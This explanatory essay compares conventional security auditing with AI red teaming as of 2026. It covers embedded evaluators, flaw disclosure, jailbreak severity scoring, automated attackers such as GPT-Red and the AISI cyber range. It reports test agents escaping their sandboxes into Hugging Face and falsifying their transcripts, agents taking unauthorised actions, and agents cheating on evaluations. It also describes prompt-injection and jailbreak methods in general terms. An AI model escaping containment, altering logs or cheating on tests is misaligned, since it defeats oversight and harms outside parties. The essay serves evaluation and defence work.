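Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

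People who work inside a company can ask the engineers what a filter is for, which an auditor would consider normal, and learn what the company has already tried. Anthropic doesn't think access is enough. It also expects evaluators to be independent and to understand how tests of AI models can go wrong. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, similarly considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

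The arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluators' work. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The assessment wasn't an attempt to break a model, so it can't show whether embedded evaluators find more flaws, but it suggests that evaluators with access to a company's most sensitive information can still be quite uncertain about what it means.

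Working in a company's offices also doesn't guarantee access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The blogger James Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' own written reasoning. METR couldn't send questions to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

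The transcripts weren't entirely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete them, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. When an intruder alters the logs in an ordinary break-in, investigators compare them with records the intruder couldn't reach. The model's activations might have provided such a record. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. He takes this to mean that nobody examined the model's internals, though the reports may have left it out. He also acknowledges that the available interpretability tools work poorly on long agent tasks.

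AISI has lost some of its early access. Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. That could explain the decision, but the article gives no official reason. The British government said in September that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

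AISI could still find flaws in Mythos 5.1 after the release, but it would have missed the period when Anthropic could most easily change the safeguards. AISI also couldn't sign up as a customer, because at the time Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations in the United States. It could have tested Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but Fable blocks some of the cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows.

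## Do the auditor's working methods carry over?

Auditors and penetration testers do a lot of work before and after the search for flaws. They agree with the client on what they may attack, report what they find, and check that the client's repair works. This work should transfer to AI more easily than tracing data through code does, because it doesn't require reading a model's weights. The planning mostly does transfer, but repair is harder because a developer can't correct a model the way a programmer corrects a line of code.

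### Agreeing what to attack

Sinha and colleagues, who want AI and conventional red teams to merge, think AI red teams are weak at planning. Their main evidence is a review that several of them wrote earlier in 2025, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, which covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming. The AI papers left out scanning and conventional exploits, and none described agreeing terms with the organisation under test or analysing its systems' vulnerabilities.

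Adversa AI's summary of the review, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers looked only at direct attacks through prompts. Only eight reported responsible disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw and allowing time to fix it before publishing. Adversa sells AI security products, and elsewhere in the summary it puts the share of jailbreaks at 85%, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

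The gap is probably smaller among working red teams. Many AI papers come from academics who are testing a new attack and have no client to agree terms with. Microsoft and OpenAI both use threat modelling to decide what to test.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to write down an attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, and keep to them. They cite criticism of jailbreak researchers who don't check whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search. Suppose one attack gets the email assistant to explain how to pick a lock, and another gets it to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. The first might work every time and the second one time in 20, but the second is much more worrying, because a burglar can already find lock-picking videos. A team that ranks attacks only by success rate would wrongly put the lock-picking attack first.

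The choice of tools also limits what a team can find. CSET compares this to testing a bank's security, where lockpicks may be essential for testing the building but could make employees suspicious of a tester trying to talk his way in. Similarly, a team equipped only to send prompts will report only on what prompts reveal, even if the client was worried about something else.

### Rules of engagement

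Before a conventional test, the red team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which cover the scope, the threat model, prohibited actions, legal protection for testers, and when they may publish. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that both sides have duties. The testers must stay within bounds, demonstrate each flaw, and argue fairly for how serious it is. The host must protect testers who act in good faith from legal action, work with them on a fix, and let them publish after a grace period.

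Most of this would suit a test of the email assistant with little change. A security consultant could draft the rules in an afternoon, requiring testers to use dummy mailboxes, forbidding them from messaging real customers, and naming an engineer to call if something goes wrong.

But outsiders who test AI models often have no such agreement. Sinha and colleagues found that leading developers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith research. An outside tester may therefore break the rules just by trying to get a dangerous answer. OpenAI stopped its enforcement system from banning the accounts of AISI's testers, but a hobbyist can't expect the same treatment.

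Evidence of a flaw can also be harmful or illegal in itself. A penetration tester can prove that a database is open by copying one dummy record, but the proof that a model gives useful instructions for a weapon may be the instructions themselves. If a model generates sexual images of children, possessing them as evidence can be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 schemes for reporting AI flaws and found that only one gave reporters guidance on this.

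An AI agent under test may also break the rules of engagement. Conventional rules restrict the testers, because a target such as a database doesn't attack other systems on its own. In AISI's cyber tests in 2026, the agents under test took 19 unauthorised actions. Rules for testing agents therefore need to limit what the target can reach as well as what the testers may do.

### Testing more than the model

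Majumdar and colleagues argue that the usual scope is much too narrow because most AI red teams look for flaws in a model and neglect the software, users and organisation around it. The teams also usually start after the developer has built the product, when it is too late to ask whether to build it.

One proposal divides red teaming into two levels. The micro level is the familiar attempt to make a model fail. The macro level covers seven stages in a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the system must never do. At retirement, it would look for private data in old backups and for other systems that still depend on the retired one.

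A macro-level team might ask whether the email assistant needs to send messages or could just leave drafts. Asking this could prevent more harm than a month of jailbreaking. The team might also ask what happens when employees stop reading their email and rely on the summaries, a risk that involves no attacker and might not appear until a year after launch.

An auditor who reviews a program's architecture before reading its code already does some of this. But the proposal asks one team to examine business motives, training data, user habits and backups, which is the work of several departments, and the team could easily do all of it badly. Companies can more realistically adopt the narrower suggestion that information should pass both ways between the levels, so that people who find a flaw in the model tell those who decide how to use it.

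Majumdar and colleagues also admit that the security methods they recommend may not transfer, because AI systems are probabilistic and their effects depend heavily on people. Sinha and colleagues are more confident, perhaps because they are thinking mainly of the attacker, who is much the same in both fields.

### Patching code and repairing a model

A programmer can fix the invoice website by adding a check that the person requesting an invoice owns it. Customers requesting their own invoices notice no change, and an auditor can confirm from the new code that the check covers every invoice number.

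Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 in a very different way in June 2026, by training a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained the classifier to block the behaviour.

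The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the other 1% got through at random, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Unlike the invoice patch, this repair has a side effect, because the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

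Anthropic considered the original bypass minor because every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also named the models, so other people could check. Anthropic thinks that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that developers can generally find and patch software flaws more easily than jailbreaks.

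The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. A jailbreak usually has variants that use the same idea with another story, language or format, and training a model or filter against one may not stop the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. A red team attacks the model, the developers train it on the findings, and the red team attacks the new version. The aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. A penetration tester usually retests to confirm that a flaw is fixed, but here the red team also uses each retest to look for new flaws.

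People disagree about how hard these repairs are. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as one reason it doesn't run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right. Anthropic trained a new filter in under three weeks, but a filter that stops today's versions of an attack may not stop somebody who is looking for a way around it.

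Developers of open-weight models have a worse problem, because they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. People also run unpatched copies of ordinary software, but they are the potential victims, so they have a reason to install the patch. Someone with an old copy of a model may be the person misusing it.

### A class of weakness and a single case

Security people have already dealt with flaws they couldn't fully repair. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and can leave traces of secret data when a prediction is wrong. Manufacturers can't remove it entirely without giving up much of that speed. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design and too widespread to replace. In both cases, according to Sinha and colleagues, the industry patches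 known attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out, and adds other layers of defence.

One proposal is for conventional red teams that test AI systems to distinguish classes of flaw from individual cases in their reports, as two public lists do for software. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as SQL injection. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual cases, such as an SQL injection flaw in one version of one product. For AI, indirect prompt injection would be a class, and an email that gets Copilot to leak data through an image address would be a case. Microsoft can fix that case without solving indirect prompt injection in general.

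Reports would be more honest if they distinguished between blocking one attack route and fixing the whole class of attack. A client who reads that a vendor has "fixed prompt injection" may connect the vendor's assistant to the payroll system. If the client instead reads that the vendor has blocked one route and that prompt injection as a class has no known remedy, they have a reason to limit what the assistant can do.

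The distinction also matters for retesting. Repeating the original attack shows whether the developer has fixed that case. To find out whether the fix covers the class, testers need variants of the attack that the developer didn't use in training. Machine learning researchers routinely hold back some test material for this reason. A penetration tester who hands over every successful prompt, as a thorough report on ordinary software might require, could have none left for retesting.

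The testers should also retest harmless requests, because a fix that stops every attack may also make the model refuse to discuss locks, chemistry or network security.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Software vendors share a standard for scoring a vulnerability's severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic drafted a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Assessors can raise the score if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

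The CJS scale differs from a rating of ordinary software because a jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is a model that someone jailbreaks to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today the same model behavior would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

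An auditor who already asks what attackers can do without the flaw will quickly understand the scale for scoring jailbreaks. Scoring a jailbreak also requires knowing what rival models can currently do, which changes much faster than the facts an auditor usually needs. The draft covers only cyber misuse, so it would not help rate bad advice to a grieving user.

### Where to report a flaw

When the same flaw affects several software vendors, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, can contact them all and arrange the timing of repairs and publication.

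AI developers need something similar because their models often share weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who discovered how to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading developers' schemes in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table combines their findings with those of Longpre and colleagues, whose survey of reporting forms mostly dates from 2025.

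| Where to report | What it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | Unpaid, and researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
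| Google's vulnerability programme | Security flaws, including some kinds of prompt attack | Sends harmful content to other channels |
| Meta's and SpaceXAI's security programmes | Conventional flaws, such as access to other people's accounts | Exclude jailbreaks |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any company's systems | Long form, with 13 required fields |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | Keeps a public record but doesn't coordinate repairs |

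Barton-Cooper has tried one of the worse reporting channels, the safety address where SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, told people to email model problems. In October 2025 he sent it a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The non-disclosure agreements are the most disputed part. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are repaired, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this a step back from ordinary security, where secrecy usually lasts a few months. It isn't clear that a participant could warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

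The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because publishing a repaired jailbreak may help people find similar ones. This justifies withholding the prompt, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret, letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair, and allowing them to tell governments and other affected developers. This compromise seems sensible, though Gleave would benefit from some of the changes because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

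To make a report useful, a software auditor can give the file and line number of the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports of AI flaws need to include the model, its version, the product the person was using and sometimes the country. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or provide a blank box for the other details. The forms have between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 reporting schemes accept anonymous reports.

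### Does AI need its own institutions?

Some researchers think AI flaws need a separate reporting system. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that machine learning raises problems the process for software vulnerabilities wasn't designed for. A software flaw is usually either exploitable or not, while a model may misbehave one time in 50. Companies can change an online model without telling users, so a flaw may disappear before anyone confirms it. Many AI flaws, such as biased pictures of secretaries, aren't security vulnerabilities at all. Longpre and Appel called for new reporting infrastructure in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), and their group proposed a disclosure centre for AI, according to Stanford HAI.

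Sinha and colleagues reply that AI vulnerabilities are the same kind as software vulnerabilities, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. This goes too far, since an image generator can produce stereotypes without anyone attacking it. They argue more convincingly that extending security institutions to AI should be quicker and cheaper than starting from scratch, because those institutions have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

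Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made a similar case in *AI Red Teaming* (2024), pointing out that ordinary software can also be dangerous and hard to test. In the 1980s, a fault in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths, and it was hard to reproduce because it depended on operations happening in the wrong order. Testers have dealt with intermittent failures like this for decades. Spring and Bawa also call all software fundamentally probabilistic, partly because no general method can predict what every program will do. But a program can be hard to predict without being random, and most programs still give the same answer to the same input.

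In practice the two sides have moved closer together. In July 2026 Longpre and his colleagues released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting any kind of AI flaw, including those with no attacker. It has six required questions and produces one report for several organisations. It connects existing reporting schemes instead of replacing them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it connects to the CERT Coordination Center, which can contact the affected companies and issue CVE numbers. A report about biased pictures can go to an incident database instead.

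The flaw-reporting tool that Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* was still a demonstration when it came out. They acknowledged that only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports, so someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models would probably still have had to contact most of them separately.

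## Which skills still need a person when attacks are automated?

A team that retests every repair with dozens of new variants of an attack will soon want a program to write the variants. Researchers and developers have built many such programs, and the best now outperform most human attackers on some tests. Language models have also started breaking into ordinary computer networks, which is traditionally the work of security professionals.

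### How the loop works

Most automated red teaming is a loop in which an attacking model writes an input, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacking model uses the score to write another input. To test the email assistant, the attacking model might write an email for the assistant to process. The judge can then be a few lines of code that check whether any private messages went to an outside address. If the harm is in what the target writes, the judge is usually another language model.

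Some automated attackers improve only within a single test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues built a search program that stores its earlier attempts, uses one language model to alter them and uses another to score the results from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler method on GPT-3.5, in which a model rewrote failed prompts. Reinforcement learning also uses the scores to adjust the attacking model's weights, so the model becomes a better attacker in general.

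Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, an open-source toolkit it released in 2024, to assemble loops like these. Bullwinkel and colleagues list its parts as prompt collections, converters that put a prompt into another form, ready-made attack strategies and scorers. It lets a tester make far more attempts than they could type. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues still wanted people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. The models used for attacks have improved a great deal since then.

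### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of that type. GPT‑Red trained alongside a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward for each valid attack, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their task.

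OpenAI built the scenarios, each with a threat model that specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An auditor might have noticed the last problem without attacking anything, because an ordinary check on who owns an order could prevent it.

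OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But GPT-5.6 learned to resist this particular attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested a model trained to resist known prompt injections. A standard set of attacks worked on it 2% of the time, while their search program succeeded 96% of the time. GPT-5.6 probably holds up much better, because GPT-Red's attacks are more varied than a standard set and OpenAI measured the 0.05% in settings it had kept out of training. An attacker that uses different methods would still be a fairer test, and OpenAI continues to use human and outside red teams.

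### People and programs against the same targets

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a website of AI hacking puzzles run by the security company Dreadnode. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and ran their search program on 29 of its scenarios. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on its own copy of an earlier prompt injection contest.

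| Comparison | Target | People | Automated attackers | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 puzzles, 2024–25 | 47.6% solved | 69.5% solved | On average 8 per session by hand and 472.5 with automation |
| Nasr and colleagues | AI agents in 29 scenarios, 2025 | 100% as a group, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Up to 800 per scenario for the program, no fixed number for people |
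| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 as an agent, 2026 | 13% of scenarios | 84% of scenarios | Not published |

The "automated attackers" on Crucible were people who used scripts for at least some of their attempts. Much of their advantage could have come from making more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, eight attempts give about an 8% chance of solving a puzzle and 472 give about 99%. People who can write a script may also be better attackers even without one.

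On two puzzles where scripts were common, about half of the people using them succeeded, and nobody working entirely by hand did. Successful hand-typed attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but this may be because few people would bother to automate a puzzle they could solve in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but their figures only weakly support this. People who combined the two solved 63.1% of puzzles, compared with 76.9% for people who used only scripts. The combined rate may be lower because people tended to combine methods when they were stuck.

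The crowd's perfect score in the contest also slightly overstates its advantage over the program. The crowd was credited with breaking a scenario if any participant broke it, and hundreds might try, while the program had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best beat the program by about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than the program. The program was weakest against GPT-5 Mini, where its success rate ranged from 47% to 81% depending on the defence, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

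The program also did better when it was given information about the design. Against one defence, it succeeded 76% of the time without this information. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the published description and the implementation, it found a strategy tailored to the defence and succeeded 95% of the time. This tests the value of inside knowledge more cleanly than the government partnerships did, because the attacker was otherwise much the same.

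GPT-Red's result reverses the one from the contest nine months earlier. OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts or hours each side had, and GPT-Red had practised on other OpenAI models, though not on these scenarios. Extra attempts could account for much of the gap. A developer might not care, because those attempts cost much less when a program makes them than when a person does.

In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. People still had to invent the technique, but a program could then search for the jailbreaks.

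### Breaking into an ordinary network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. AISI's earlier simulations contained a weak route for a model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that Zero Energy had no deliberate way in, and that both models broke in without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. In April, according to AISI, the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended network succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

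*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes models that started with a computer on the network, no login details for the company's systems and one objective, to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. Votipka's reverse engineers worked in much the same way. Making and testing guesses looked like one of the most transferable parts of an auditor's skill, and models can now do it too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, far less than a penetration tester would charge for two days.

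In 2025, models still needed a lot of help from people to carry out attacks. *Incalmo* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks with a purpose-built system around it, but in only three with the best earlier set-up. Designing such a system was a valuable skill then, but it may already be less valuable now that models can build some of their own tools. However, AISI thinks better supporting software could still improve their results.

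Finding new flaws in real products remains harder for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A security researcher who can do that work still has an advantage over GPT-6 Astra, but planning a career around that advantage would be risky.

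### Choosing the harm and building the test

People decided what each of these attackers should attack. OpenAI's staff defined success for GPT-Red, and AISI chose the administrator's password as the target. A language model could help with that decision by suggesting possibilities. For the email assistant, it would probably list leaked messages, fraud and misleading summaries in seconds, and it might think of something the red team had missed.

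The company would still have to decide which harms justify delaying a launch. That depends on who could get hurt and how much risk the company is entitled to take on their behalf, so somebody has to answer for the choice even if the model is more capable. The comparisons didn't test whether people rank harms better than models do, so the case for keeping a person here is mostly about responsibility.

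Building a realistic test takes more technical skill, and even experts make mistakes. Despite the outside help, Zero Energy's router had a configuration error that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. This gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AI can probably take over some of this work. In July 2026 AISI published a case study in which it used leading models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. A model could plausibly check a simulated network in the same way, or build most of one. Somebody would still have to tell it that the real company's accountants all share a login, or that nobody has updated the payroll server since 2019. A good security consultant knows to ask employees about such things.

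### Noticing a new kind of failure

In 2025 it was reasonable to think that new attacks came from people, because programs reused old ones. Nasr and colleagues reviewed their search program's successful attacks and noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet.

Inventing attacks no longer requires a person. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI's team had never seen, which plants text that imitates the target's own reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 and is now below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

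GPT-Red found a new route to a failure that OpenAI had already defined, whereas the testers who heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice noticed one that nobody had listed. A loop that rewards an attacker for stealing data would have scored those conversations zero and missed the failure.

AISI's own cyber tests had a similar gap in 2026, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The tests measured how often the agents hacked successfully, which doesn't show whom they attacked along the way. A person has to review what the agents did, as well as their scores, to find that out.

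No team could read every step of thousands of long runs unaided, but another model could do part of the reviewing. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. A model may prove good at flagging odd behaviour, but it will also flag plenty that is harmless, just as the blue team wrongly accused some models of sandbagging. People will have to judge the unfamiliar cases, at least until they have written down what counts as a failure.

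### Checking the judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm when attacks are automated. Suppose an automated attacker makes 100,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed, and the judge correctly counts all 100 but also counts 1% of the failures as successes. The report will list 1,099 successes, and about nine in ten will be false. In practice it could be worse, because the attacker learns from the judge's score and may get better at exploiting any weakness in the judge instead of breaking the target.

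Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. In their contest, software decided whether an agent had carried out the attacker's task. Even this fairly definite test sometimes gave the wrong result, and human judges had to settle appeals.

Model judges can disagree on simple questions too. Mulla and colleagues used two models to identify which sessions on Crucible were automated. Claude 3.7 counted 580 and GPT-4o counted 881. At most one of these totals can be right, and adding a third model wouldn't show which was closer.

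Newer models haven't solved the problem, and may have made it worse. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the right answer by cheating looks successful if the judge checks only the answer. Someone who has broken into real systems is well placed to notice that an agent never exploited the flaw it was supposed to find. A chemist has to check chemistry answers, for the same reason that Microsoft and OpenAI recruit subject experts.

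A second judge from another company would catch some errors, though both may make some of the same mistakes. To estimate how often both are wrong, a team needs to check a sample of the results in a more reliable way, usually by hand. In the example above, a specialist who examined 50 randomly chosen "successes" would find only four or five real ones on average, and would know at once that something was wrong with the judge.

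### Working out what a result means

A model broke into a hardened network for $168, but that doesn't mean it could do the same to any company. AISI had made the attack easier by switching off the models' safeguards and disabling a Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation. It also helped that the network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to the attack. On the other hand, the network was small and new, with none of the old systems that most real networks have and that often give attackers a way in.

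A network defender can judge how much these differences matter far better than someone who knows only the success rate. A capable model could also explain them, perhaps better than a junior analyst. But AISI could list them only because it knew how it had built the network, and a model given only the scores would have had to guess what they were.

Reading a defence's design can make an attack unnecessary. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, they could tell from the design that the attack would fail, because the malicious text arrived too late to change what the agent did. Reading the design gave a firmer answer than hundreds of failed attacks would have. It also showed that such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

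Reviewers of the field tend to favour combining people with automation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and inconsistent, but recommends that people direct automated testing. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should leave room for testers to develop their skills.

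The reverse engineers in Votipka's study recognised what mattered in a program because they had spent years looking at others. If automated tools carry out all the routine attacks, new testers will have fewer chances to gain that experience, and companies may find it harder to hire people who can tell when an automated judge is wrong. Companies could have trainees attack some targets by hand, even when a tool would be quicker, and compare their findings with the tool's.
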